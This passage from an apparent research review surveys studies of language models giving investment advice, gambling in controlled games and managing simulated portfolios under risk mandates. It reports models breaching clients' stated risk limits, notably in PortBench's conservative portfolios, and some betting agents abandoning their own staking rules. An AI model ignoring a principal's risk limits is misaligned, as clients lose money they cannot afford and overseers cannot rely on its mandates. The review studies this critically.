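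Human advisers' legal duty of suitability is a standard for judging the results. Under this duty, a client's willingness to take risk covers stated tolerance and objectives, while capacity to take risk covers financial resources, time horizon and the need for ready cash, as Ross and Lo (2026) explain in *One Size Fits None*. European Union and Swiss rules also require advisers to establish a client's risk profile (Hens and Nordlie, 2024). A suitable portfolio should therefore change when the client's stated tolerance changes or when the client can no longer afford a loss.

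### Changing only the risk answer

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of whether models respond to a person's willingness to take risk. It uses 800 real households from an American survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would take, with four possible answers. Seven current models each recommended a stock allocation for every household twice, once using the 2007 answer and once using the 2009 answer. Only that answer changed between the two prompts, while age, income, wealth and education stayed the same.

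Changing the answer moved the recommended share in stocks by an average of 24 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 35 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the other five models in between. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the models were responding to the answer and not just varying at random. These shifts are large, since going from 25% to 50% in stocks means halving γ from 5 to 2.5 under the stock figures used earlier.

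The researchers also described 100 households at every point on a risk tolerance scale from 0 to 10. The recommended stock share rose by between 5.3 and 7.8 percentage points per step, depending on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any client who answered 0. Human advisers seem to respond less to declared tolerance. Bakshi and colleagues cite an experiment by Rumpf and colleagues in which a model's advice was about three times as sensitive to it as that of professionals and laypeople.

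### What else affects the recommendation

Ross and Lo studied how much the rest of the client's profile matters. They generated 1,000 fictional clients aged 25 to 75, with incomes from $15,000 to $920,000, savings from nothing to about $8 million, and one of four risk labels from "conservative" to "aggressive". To separate the effect of each characteristic, they made them almost uncorrelated, so that an old client was about as likely as a young one to be rich or aggressive. GPT-4o and three sizes of the newer GPT-5.4 then divided each client's money among 20 products, ranging from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

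For each type of asset, the researchers fitted a surrogate, a simple statistical model that predicts the recommended allocation from the client's characteristics. The surrogate for GPT-4o's stock allocations explained 88% of their variation. Unlike a language model, a surrogate can show directly how much each characteristic contributes to its predictions. Ross and Lo scaled these contributions into shares s₁, s₂, and so on, which add up to 1, and calculated

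feature concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

If one characteristic has a share of 0.88 and another has 0.12, the concentration is 0.88² + 0.12², or about 0.79. Ten equally important characteristics would give 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. GPT-4o's stock allocations had a concentration of 0.78, close to the first case.

Ross and Lo report that stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight in most models, though their detailed results for stocks start at 53.5%. The table shows this share with and without web search.

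| Model | Stocks | Stocks, with search | Bonds | Bonds, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.4 spread its weight across more client characteristics than GPT-4o. In deciding how much cash a client should hold, GPT-4o gave 82% of the weight to the client's stated risk tolerance. GPT-5.4 gave the most weight, 30%, to the client's liquid assets, which reflect capacity to take risk.

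In the search condition, the models had to look up interest rates, market performance and economic conditions before answering. When search was optional, they never used it. Searching made the portfolios more diversified, but it made the GPT-5.4 models' recommendations more alike from one client to the next. For the full-size GPT-5.4, the average similarity between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Search cut the weight of stated tolerance in GPT-4o's cash allocations by almost half, to 42%, but had mixed effects on stocks and bonds. Ross and Lo report that search raised the feature concentration of GPT-4o's stock allocations by 16%. That conflicts with their own table, since a top feature share of 80.8% allows a concentration of at most 0.69.

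Ross and Lo call this reliance on one or two facts "heuristic collapse", and conclude that a model can match a client's stated tolerance closely and still give unsuitable advice. The conclusion is sound, but the importance shares can't show how often models give such advice. For example, an adviser could put 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% in stocks according to the client's stated tolerance, but only 10% for the one client in ten who has no savings to fall back on. This adviser would protect every client who can't afford a loss, yet stated tolerance alone would explain 68% of the variation in stock allocations, well inside the range that Ross and Lo found.

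Other studies looked at capacity more directly. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 chose among portfolios with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks for 1,000 clients, five times each. Stated tolerance and time horizon had the most influence, but income and age also mattered. Raising a client's income from $50,000 to $300,000 multiplied the odds of a riskier recommendation by 10 for GPT 5.5 and by 2.8 for Claude. These models therefore respond to some aspects of capacity. However, the client profiles didn't include savings or debts, so the study doesn't show whether the models would account for a client's lack of savings.

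The evidence on savings and debts is less favorable. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Leibniz Institute SAFE in Frankfurt, gave leading models the same portfolio problem for 21 countries, each in its own language. The models did not account for the household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it. In Bakshi and colleagues' test, the models recommended an average of 85% in stocks to clients under 40 who answered 10 out of 10 on the risk question, and 55% to clients 60 or over who gave the same answer. But the risk answer affected their recommendations about as much for poor households as for rich ones.

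Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for advice, then simulated what would happen to people who followed the replies throughout their lives. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended holding a smaller share of investments in stocks with age and keeping sizeable savings buffers. This is compatible with the SAFE result, because a model can apply general rules like these without working out what a particular household can afford to lose.

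Models also differ in how much stock they recommend for the same stated risk tolerance. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* describes a 45-year-old with moderate tolerance, a 30-year horizon and an income of $300,000. GPT 5.5 had an estimated 4% chance of recommending that this investor hold 90% in stocks, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### A willing client who cannot afford the loss

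Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. According to Ross and Lo, they found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate under modern portfolio theory, in which an investor's attitude to risk determines the split between risky and safe assets. Client autonomy is another argument for following the stated tolerance, because the money belongs to the client, and an adviser who hears "aggressive" and quietly buys something milder has not honored the client's wishes.

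Suppose a client has $30,000, describes herself as aggressive, and must pay $25,000 in tuition next June. If "aggressive" means γ = 2, the formula from the first section puts 62.5% of the account, or $18,750, in stocks. If stocks then fall by a third, she loses $6,250 and is $1,250 short of the tuition. An agent can't infer that she is willing to miss the payment just because she described herself as aggressive.

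The formula can subtract the tuition bill from the client's wealth, just as it adds safe future income, as the first section explained. That leaves her $5,000 to take risks with, and γ = 2 puts $3,125 of it in stocks, about 10% of the account. She could pay the tuition even if those stocks became worthless. This portfolio reflects her willingness to take risks as fully as the first one does, because it applies the same γ to the money she can afford to lose. An agent can therefore defer to her statement and still respect her capacity, and one that puts 62.5% of the account in stocks has misread what she asked for.

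The case is harder if she answers that she understands the danger and would rather risk the tuition, because her willingness to take risk now conflicts with her capacity to bear it. Under the suitability standard, a human adviser should not recommend the portfolio, but the standard doesn't settle what an agent should do if its only job is to carry out her orders. The agent could reasonably warn her about the shortfall and then either comply or openly decline. It should not buy a safer portfolio without telling her, because she would then own something she had rejected.

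Capacity can also justify taking less risk than a client asked for, but not more. Being able to afford a loss doesn't mean that a rich client who wants no risk has asked for stocks. Models can get this wrong too. When Bakshi and colleagues added a line to the prompt warning that people's answers to the risk question are not very reliable, the average stock allocation for clients who had refused all financial risk rose from 4% to 22%.

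### Unstable answers and unsure clients

People's answers to questions about risk tolerance often change. In the survey that Bakshi and colleagues used, 41% of people chose a different answer after two years. The 2008 financial crisis came between the two interviews, so some people's risk tolerance had probably changed. But in a smaller study with no crisis, about a third of participants changed their answers by at least two points on the 0-to-10 scale within six months. A model that follows every answer closely will give such people very different portfolios for no good reason.

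Bakshi and colleagues calculated how far an adviser should move if part of each answer is noise. They treated the correlation between the two survey answers, ρ = 0.47, as the answer's reliability. The household's age, income and other facts predicted a share R² = 0.21 of the variation in answers. The fraction of a change in the answer that an adviser should treat as a real change in attitude is then

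λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

(This λ is unrelated to loss aversion.) By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have. The result depends on how much of the change was noise. Assuming a reliability of 0.8, which is higher than the researchers had seen for any single question, six models still overreacted by 30% to 50%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 was about right.

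Asking the client worked much better than warning the model. In a scripted test, each household's new answer was one level away from its old one. When the models gave advice immediately, this difference moved the recommended stock share by an average of 33.5 points. When the adviser first asked about the difference and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the share moved by only 1.9 points. If the client confirmed the change, the models responded at least as strongly as when they gave advice immediately. The warning roughly halved their response to both mistakes and real changes.

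Unlike the scripted clients, real ones often don't know what they want. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 64 people talk to an adviser built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The adviser identified their preferences with an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.85 for a human expert. For the risk-taking investor profile, its accuracy was only 0.53. When the adviser misunderstood what people wanted, it could steer them toward unsuitable assets, and they didn't notice. They even preferred an extroverted version that gave worse advice. Current models may well be better at identifying preferences, but a client's satisfaction is weak evidence that an agent has understood the client's risk tolerance.

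A comparison with bankers was more favorable to the models. Hens and Nordlie gave ten written client cases to GPT-4, Google's Bard and bank experts. In half of the cases, the risk profiles the models assigned showed no statistically significant difference from the experts', and the differences in the other half had little economic importance. But the cases supplied the facts that an adviser would normally have to get from the client.

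### Risks beyond the share in stocks

Two portfolios with the same share in stocks can carry very different risks, as the example of the ten chip makers showed. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked GPT-3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 for a person aged 15, 30 or 50 who was willing to take few, some or many risks. They compared the suggested portfolios with a fund that holds shares from around the world. They measured five sources of risk or cost: concentration in one country, concentration in one industry, buying whatever investors have recently traded most, picking individual stocks or actively managed funds, and fees.

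The recommended portfolios had more than 93% of their stock holdings in American companies, compared with 59% for the world fund. More than half of the money went into single stocks or actively managed funds. Up to 28% was in the three most heavily traded stocks of the previous three months, compared with 9% of the world fund. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested later, showed the same general pattern. All of these models are old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

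The models adapted to the client's stated tolerance. The share in heavily traded stocks was as low as 0.67% for cautious clients and as high as 38% for bold ones. Some of the study's measures are a poor fit for cautious clients, because the world fund contains only stocks. Copilot put over 46% of cautious clients' money into government bond funds. That is a sensible response to caution, but the study counted it as industry concentration.

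Winder and colleagues then tried three additions to the prompt, using only ChatGPT. A request to pay no management fees had no clear effect on fees, and 48% of the money still went into single stocks or active funds. A broader instruction to avoid poor diversification, concentration and active management worked better. It reduced the share in heavily traded stocks to about the level of the world fund and cut the share in active investments by over 32%. About 80% of the stock holdings were still American, however. A request to invest in a socially responsible way increased active investments by over 29% and shifted money toward utilities. A principal who adds a goal unrelated to risk may therefore change the portfolio's risks unintentionally.

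### "Risk-seeking" and "risk-neutral" prompts

In the studies above, the models generally distinguished between risk levels, but *AlphaAgents* (Zhao, Garber and colleagues, 2025) found two levels that its agents barely distinguished. The team, from the asset manager BlackRock, built three agents on GPT-4o to study a company's accounts, news coverage and share price. The agents debated each of 15 technology stocks until they agreed whether to buy or sell, and the portfolio gave every chosen stock equal weight. The instructions described the investor as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking.

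The risk-seeking prompt produced nearly the same output as the risk-neutral one, so the researchers dropped it from their final evaluation. They saw this as a limit of using prompts to distinguish neighboring risk profiles. The design may also have contributed, because the share-price agent had already accepted all 15 stocks under the risk-neutral prompt and, with equal weights, could not put more money into the riskiest ones. Similarly, in the auction in the previous section, sellers that were already cautious barely reacted to an instruction to be risk-averse.

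The risk-averse prompt reduced the debating agents' portfolio to a handful of stocks, but it is unclear whether that made it safer. If every stock has a volatility of 40% and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, going from fifteen stocks to four raises the portfolio's volatility from about 29% to 32%. The remaining stocks would have to be noticeably less volatile than the rest to offset the lost diversification. According to the paper, the cautious portfolios limited losses over the four-month test, but they all had larger drawdowns. The agents could choose only among technology stocks and could not keep part of the money in cash, which is the simplest way to reduce risk.

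## Controlled gambling experiments

Gambling experiments can show what a model does after losing money, because the model bets, sees the result and decides whether to bet again. The experimenter sets the odds, so anyone can calculate whether each bet was worth making.

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested six models in thousands of such games. Their revised version for the 2026 NeurIPS conference measures loss chasing differently from the preprint and adds experiments that separate possible causes.

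### The slot machine

Every game starts with $100, and in each round the model can place a bet or stop and keep its money. The slot machine has a 30% chance of paying three times the stake and otherwise pays nothing. A $10 bet therefore returns 0.3 × $30 = $9 on average, a loss of 10%. The Kelly formula gives a stake of (0.3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3), or −5% of the bankroll, and a negative stake means not betting. A risk-neutral player would also refuse to bet, and a risk-averse player has even more reason to refuse.

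In half of the games, every bet is $10. In the other half, the model chooses its stake each round, from $5 up to $100 if its balance allows. The basic prompt says only that the model is playing a slot machine at a casino, and shows its balance and past results. The researchers added up to five elements to this prompt: an instruction to set its own target, an instruction to maximize its reward, a hint that a hidden pattern may exist, the size of the payout, and the chance of winning. They tested all 32 combinations, with 50 games per combination for each kind of stake, or 3,200 games per model.

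### Measuring loss chasing

All three of the study's indicators use the share of the balance that the model bets in a round:

share = bet / balance before the bet

Betting aggressiveness is the average share. Extreme betting is the fraction of rounds in which the share is at least one half. Loss chasing is the rise in the share after a loss.

Suppose a model bets $10 of its $100 and loses. If it then bets $20 of the remaining $90, the share of its money at stake rises from 10% to 22%. Even repeating the $10 bet raises the share to 11%, because the balance is smaller. To avoid an increase, the model has to bet $9 or less.

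Games with fixed stakes show how much of the rise in the share bet is mechanical. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the round number and the share of its balance that it bet was 0.11 with fixed stakes and 0.44 when it chose the stakes, so most of its escalation came from its own choices.

The 2025 preprint counted increases in the dollar amount bet instead. By that measure, four models raised their bets more often after winning streaks (15% to 22% of the time) than after losing streaks (7% to 10%). Someone who checked only the size of each bet could miss the growing risk when an agent keeps betting $10 while its balance falls from $100 to $20.

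### Fixed and chosen stakes

Models almost never went bankrupt with fixed $10 stakes. When they chose their own, bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed stakes | Bankrupt, chosen stakes | Total bet per game, fixed | Total bet per game, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | $18 | $128 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | $26 | $82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $58 | $177 |
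| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $51 | $483 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $90 | $570 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $38 | $182 |

This comparison exaggerates the effect of letting models choose their bets. A player who starts with $100 and bets $10 a round needs at least ten losing rounds to go bankrupt, and the models played only two to nine rounds on average. A player who can bet the full $100 can go bankrupt in one round, and Gemini lost everything on its first bet in 320 of its 769 bankruptcies.

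Lee and colleagues therefore ran more games in which the fixed stake equaled the largest stake a model could bet when it chose its own. Each cell below gives the bankruptcy rate over 50 games with fixed stakes, then over 50 games with chosen stakes.

| Model | $10 | $30 | $50 | $70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% / 2% | 0% / 20% | 4% / 26% | 0% / 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% / 12% | 2% / 40% | 30% / 56% | 2% / 56% |
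| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% / 16% | 12% / 66% | 66% / 84% | 20% / 62% |

Models that chose their stakes bet less per round than models with fixed stakes, but went bankrupt more often. At the $70 cap, Gemini's average bet was $64.50 with fixed stakes and $47.90 with chosen ones. But it played twice as many rounds when it could choose, and its total bets rose from $188 to $282 per game. The difference in bankruptcy rates was smaller, but still present, between games with the same total amount bet.

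These games used all five additions to the prompt. With the basic prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt at any cap, whether or not they chose their stakes. Letting models choose their stakes raised the risk of bankruptcy mainly when the prompt also encouraged them or gave them information.

### Revising the stake after each round

A model that chooses its own stake can pick the first amount, change it later, and perhaps bet everything it has. The researchers separated these freedoms with Llama 3.1 8B.

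| Rule for the stake | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Chosen once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Revised each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Revised each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

Letting the model choose its stake once made little difference. When it could revise its stake each round, the bankruptcy rate jumped to 85%, although its average bet fell. The average bet times the number of rounds comes to about $68 wagered per game under the first rule and about $490 under the third. The slot machine keeps an average of 10% of the money wagered, so the expected loss rises from about $7 to $49.

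The rules of the game may partly explain this. A model that loses a fixed $70 bet can continue only by betting its remaining $30, and most stop. A model that can change its stake may continue with a much smaller bet, and Llama always did. Each small bet looks prudent, but here small bets also made it easy to keep playing a losing game.

### Targets that move

The researchers used a second game to study self-set goals. Each round offers several gambles and a safe exit that ends the game. In the version for the two open models, one gamble has a 50% chance of returning 1.8 times the stake, another a 25% chance of 3.6 times, and a third a 10% chance of 9 times. All three lose 10% of the stake on average, so the choice among them shows the appetite for large swings.

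Asking the models to set their own target nearly doubled the average bankruptcy rate, from 19% to 36%. GPT-4o mini went from 16% to 50%, GPT-4.1 mini from 6% to 33%, Claude from 21% to 42% and Gemini from 51% to 68%. The rates for the two open models barely changed. Some of the GPT models' replies broke off before the final decision, so software had to guess it. Claude and Gemini gave complete replies, and their combined bankruptcy rate still rose by about half.

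The models also raised their targets during play in 49% of the games where they had been asked to set one, compared with 14% of the games where they had not. The 14% includes phrases such as "reach $150" that may not have been targets. Under a stricter count for the four closed models, the rate was about 33% with the request and nearly zero without it.

A winning player who raises their target keeps betting past the point where they would have stopped. Even on a fair machine, a player with $100 has at most a 50% chance of reaching $200 before going broke, a 25% chance of reaching $400, and a 12.5% chance of reaching $800. The odds on this slot machine are worse. A player who doubles the target whenever it comes within reach will almost certainly go broke eventually.

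A target above the current balance also gives a losing player a reason to continue. After its balance fell to $66, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it wanted to reach at least $100 and needed to gain $34 or more. In a search for key phrases, all six models mentioned recovering losses more often when they had a target. On the slot machine, Gemma stopped playing in 64% of sampled decisions without the goal instruction and in 6% with it.

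Nobody had told the models to keep their first target, so none of this was disobedience. But someone who asks an agent to "set a goal and work toward it" may unintentionally give it a reason to take more than moderate risk.

### Telling the model that betting loses money

The models may not have worked out that the game was unfavorable. Two of the prompt additions gave them the payout and the chance of winning, which were enough to calculate this. In the four models analyzed this way, bankruptcy rates were 5 to 8 percentage points lower for prompts with both facts than for other prompts with the same number of additions. But 42% of the games with four additions, including both facts, ended in bankruptcy.

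The researchers then told the models outright that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once would maximize expected value. When the models could choose stakes of up to $70, this lowered the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to zero for Gemma, and from 82% to 47% for Llama. Across five models, the average gap in bankruptcy rates between chosen and fixed stakes shrank from 22 to 8 percentage points. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, so the instruction could not lower their rates.

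This is the closest the study comes to testing prompt-level guidance, and the guidance mostly worked. Difficult arithmetic can't explain Llama's remaining bankruptcies, since the prompt contained the answer. But an instruction about expected value differs from a risk tolerance because it rules out this slot machine for everyone. A risk tolerance matters most when a bet is favorable on average but could cause large losses.

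### Evidence from inside the models

A language model passes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, from one layer of its network to the next. Lee and colleagues used a program to break the hidden states of Llama and Gemma into simpler features. After removing the effects of the balance and round number, they could use these features to predict about 11% of the remaining variation in Llama's betting share on the slot machine, and 17% in Gemma's. The features therefore contain some real information about betting, but too little to predict individual bets reliably.

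The researchers also changed the hidden states directly. They subtracted the average state before cautious bets from the average state before unusually bold ones. Adding this difference during play raised the models' bets. Removing it lowered the average bet from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8% for Gemma, and from 21.1% to 15.9% for Llama. Because the prompt stayed the same, this is evidence that the hidden states influence bet size.

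The direction the researchers used to predict bets had no such effect, so a tool that detects risky play may not be able to restrain it. The results also transferred only partly between games. On Gemma, seven of ten combinations behaved as predicted, one short of the pass mark the researchers had set in advance. They did not trace the mechanism further, and none of the evidence implies that a model craves a bet the way a person with a gambling addiction does.

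### What a mandate would have to restrain

No principal had stated a risk tolerance in these games, so the models that went bankrupt did not violate one. The casino setting may also have encouraged the models to role-play as gamblers. All six models were small or are now old. Most leading models of 2026 are close to risk-neutral on small gambles (see the section on lottery choices), and a risk-neutral player would refuse to play this slot machine. These models might well stop at once under the basic prompt, but that wouldn't show how they would behave after setting their own target.

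The study is still useful for designing a mandate because it identifies behavior that a limit on bet size does not prevent. Even with a $10 cap, the three models that chose their stakes went bankrupt in 2%, 12% and 16% of games. A dollar cap becomes looser as the account shrinks, since $10 is 10% of $100 but 50% of $20. A cap of 10% of the current balance would shrink with the account and, with a minimum bet of $5, would end the game once the balance fell below $50.

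A stop after a 10% drawdown, like the one in the $10,000 account in the first section, would take effect sooner. A player who lost the first $10 bet would have to quit with $90 left. Such a stop limits continued play, which caused most of the losses in Llama's games, but Lee and colleagues did not test whether a model would obey one.

### A gambler with a stated attitude to risk

One slot-machine experiment did include instructions about risk. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) gave GPT-4.1 three identities with different balances and instructions. Each identity played 150 sessions of up to 50 rounds.

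| Identity | Balance | Instruction | Average rounds | Average bet as share of starting balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| Middle-income | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 | 4.5% |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 | 13.5% |

The rounds include the decision to stop, so the rich player usually left without betting. It placed only 16 bets in all 150 sessions.

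Dubedy interprets the differences as prospect theory emerging without instruction, with the poor player taking risks to escape a loss. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 followed its instructions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the richest player always received the most cautious instruction and the poorest the boldest. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to give the same instruction to players with different balances, and different instructions to players with the same balance.

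The poor player's results also raise doubts about the word "calculated". One of the three machines paid double with a 35% chance, so players lost an average of 30 cents per dollar bet. Another broke even, and the third paid better after losses. GPT-4.1 had to infer this from its results, and it rated the losing machine almost as fair as the break-even one (54 versus 60 out of 100). Its estimate of the risk barely changed as the poor player's sessions went on. GPT-4.1 accounted for its principal's willingness to accept risk, but it was poor at judging which risks were worth taking, and someone with only $50 can't easily absorb the resulting losses.

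### Knowing the Kelly rule and using it

The Kelly rule is a more precise instruction because it turns a probability into a stake. For a coin that pays even money, *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) gives the stake as 2p − 1, where p is the probability of winning, so a 60% chance of winning calls for a stake of 20% of current wealth. At this stake, wealth grows by about 2% per flip in the long run. A 40% stake doubles the average gain per flip, but the larger losses cause wealth to shrink slowly over time.

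Models can use this rule in their answers and still overbet. Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders?* (2026) describes a test in which four AI systems gave excellent answers, all based on the Kelly criterion, about how to bet on a biased coin, but then bet too aggressively on stocks and bonds. Gemini and Grok used leverage of about 12 to 1 on stocks and 11 to 1 on bonds, and both lost money on average even though their trades had a slight edge. Grok would have made a profit with bets 60% smaller, and Gemini with bets 90% smaller. Among people who played the same game, many took too much risk and quite a few took very little.

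*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a longer task. Five models bet on every matchday of the 2023–24 English Premier League football season, with instructions to maximize the long-run growth of their money. They wrote their own forecasting programs and set their own rules for how much to bet. Each model played the season five times, and every model lost money on average. GPT-5.4 lost 8%, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11% and Kimi K2.5 lost 90%. Six of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy.

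Poor forecasts were the main cause of the losses, but many agents also failed to carry out their own staking plans. Nearly all of them discussed Kelly stakes, but in seven runs the agent wrote code for the rule and never used it when betting. One Kimi K2.5 agent wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes, then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on one match because its command was malformed. Software that capped every order would have stopped that bet. An agent can therefore break a staking rule that it has coded correctly and intends to follow.

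The stronger models sometimes reduced their bets instead of chasing losses. One Opus 4.6 agent cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of drawdowns. A GPT-5.4 agent concluded that it couldn't beat the bookmakers and bet pennies for most of the season. Other agents became reckless. A GLM-5 agent lost its earlier winnings by backing outsiders, and a Kimi agent overrode its own Kelly calculation to stake everything on its last bet. The agents had set their own betting rules, though, so abandoning them did not break a principal's instructions.

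Following the rule exactly can also be dangerous. On the first matchday, an Opus 4.6 agent considered betting on Burnley, a newly promoted team, against the champions, Manchester City. The bookmaker's odds implied a 12.5% chance of a Burnley win, but the agent's program estimated 40.1%. The full Kelly stake was therefore (0.401 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125), or about 32% of the bankroll. The agent followed the rule and bet a quarter of that, about 8%, or £17 of its £220. If the bookmaker's estimate was right, the agent should have bet nothing. It also placed two smaller bets on the same match, bringing the total to nearly 13% of its money, and lost all three.

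The same problem appears with forecasts for prediction markets. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), Kelly stakes based on models' own estimates wiped out many models' bankrolls. A principal who writes "never bet more than a quarter of the Kelly amount" therefore sets a limit that the agent can raise by becoming more confident. Software could check the agent's arithmetic, but it would also need a trustworthy probability. A cap on the share of the bankroll doesn't depend on a probability estimate. The only Opus 4.6 agent that finished the season with a profit combined quarter-Kelly stakes with a cap of 8% of its bankroll.

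## Simulated portfolios run under a risk mandate

An agent that manages a portfolio has to make new decisions every week or month, as price changes alter the size of each holding. Several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) simulate this with past or live prices and no real money. Most of them don't give the agent a client. *PORTBENCH* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) compares its benchmark with twelve earlier financial ones, only two of which consider an investor's profile. In StockBench, for example, agents trade the shares of 20 large American companies, and the benchmark scores only their returns and risk. Such a test can measure an agent's losses but not whether the agent went against a client's wishes.

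A benchmark that sets a risk mandate can also check each holding against a hard limit to find breaches, and change the client's stated risk tolerance to measure how far the holdings move in response. PortBench does both. RISCTrade, a July 2026 benchmark by Wenliang Huang and colleagues, tests compliance with risk mandates in several markets, according to its full title in the references of *TradeGauntlet* (2026).

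### PortBench's three mandates

PortBench replays past markets. On each decision date, a model receives its current portfolio, 60 trading days of prices, economic figures, news and the correlations between assets. It can invest in 98 assets: 43 shares and stock funds, 16 commodities, 15 bond investments, 10 real-estate investments, 10 cryptocurrencies and 4 cash-like investments. The ten models all come from Chinese developers and include DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1.

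Each model runs a conservative, a balanced and an aggressive portfolio. The three profiles cap shares and cryptocurrencies together at 40%, 65% and 90% of the account, and allow drawdowns of up to 10%, 20% and 35%. The conservative portfolio must also keep at least 40% in bonds and cash, and the balanced one at least 20%. The prompt states these limits, but the simulator doesn't enforce them and carries out any allocation the model proposes.

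The model reaches each decision through three prompts. It first gives its view of the market, then gives each asset a buy, sell or hold signal, and finally sets the percentage of the portfolio to put in each asset. The client's profile appears only in the first two prompts. The third provides the signals and market statistics, so the profile can affect the percentages only through the signals.

The main test covers 2024, a good year for shares, with eleven monthly decisions per portfolio. Three further tests use weekly decisions and cover periods of market stress: the Chinese market shock of 2015–16, the Covid crash of 2020 and the decline of 2022.

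### A cap is not a target

The cap on shares and cryptocurrencies is 50 percentage points higher for the aggressive profile than for the conservative one, but the models' holdings of these assets were an average of 17.5 points higher. When Zhao, Chen and Su compared the same model's two portfolios on the same date, the aggressive one held more of these assets in 103 of 110 cases.

The caps only set maximums, so the gap between 50 and 17.5 doesn't show that the models broke any rule. A model that held 30% in shares under every profile would satisfy all three caps while ignoring the client's stated risk tolerance. A model that went from 50% in shares under the conservative profile to 95% under the aggressive one would be responding strongly to risk tolerance, but it would breach the cap both times.

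The appropriate size of the response depends on what the labels mean. With the stock figures used earlier, an investor with γ = 5 holds 25% in stocks and one with γ = 2 holds 62.5%. Both are well under the corresponding caps, and they differ by 37.5 points. If "conservative" and "aggressive" correspond roughly to these two investors, the models responded about half as much as they should have. They also responded less than the models in Bakshi and colleagues' study of one-time recommendations, which changed their stock allocations by 24 to 35 points on average when a client's risk answer changed.

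PortBench's sequence of prompts may explain part of this weak response. In a separate experiment with the balanced profile, Zhao, Chen and Su replaced the models' buy and sell signals with those of a reference rule and let the models continue. The score for the signals rose by 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score for the final percentages rose by only 0.02, and in 39 of 110 cases it fell. If the percentages depend so little on the signals, a risk preference that acts only through the signals will have a limited effect. A model that saw the client's profile while setting the percentages might have responded more strongly.

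### Holdings outside the limits

The comparison of averages can't reveal breaches, but PortBench also checked every 2024 allocation against the cap on shares and cryptocurrencies and the minimum for bonds and cash. The table combines the results for all ten models, and its volatility figures are averages across them.

| Profile | Cap on shares and crypto | Allocations within both limits | Volatility in 2024 |
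|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40% | 2 of 110 | 9.7% |
| Balanced | 65% | 31 of 110 | 12.3% |
| Aggressive | 90% | 83 of 110 | 14.7% |

Under the conservative profile, nine of the ten models broke at least one limit in every decision. The tenth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, met both limits in two of its eleven decisions. The conservative client got the least protection despite needing it most. On average, the conservative portfolios were slightly more volatile than an equally weighted portfolio of all the assets (9.4% volatility).

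Two models show that complying with a client's risk limits has little to do with responding to the client's risk profile. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's volatility barely changed with the profile, at 9.9% for conservative, 10.3% for balanced and 9.7% for aggressive. Its compliance rate still rose from 0% to 55% to 100%, because the limits loosened. GLM-5.1 responded strongly, with volatility rising from 11.0% to 17.9%, but it never met both limits under the conservative or balanced profile. It still came first in PortBench's main ranking under all three profiles, because that ranking measures agreement with reference decisions, not compliance with the client's limits.

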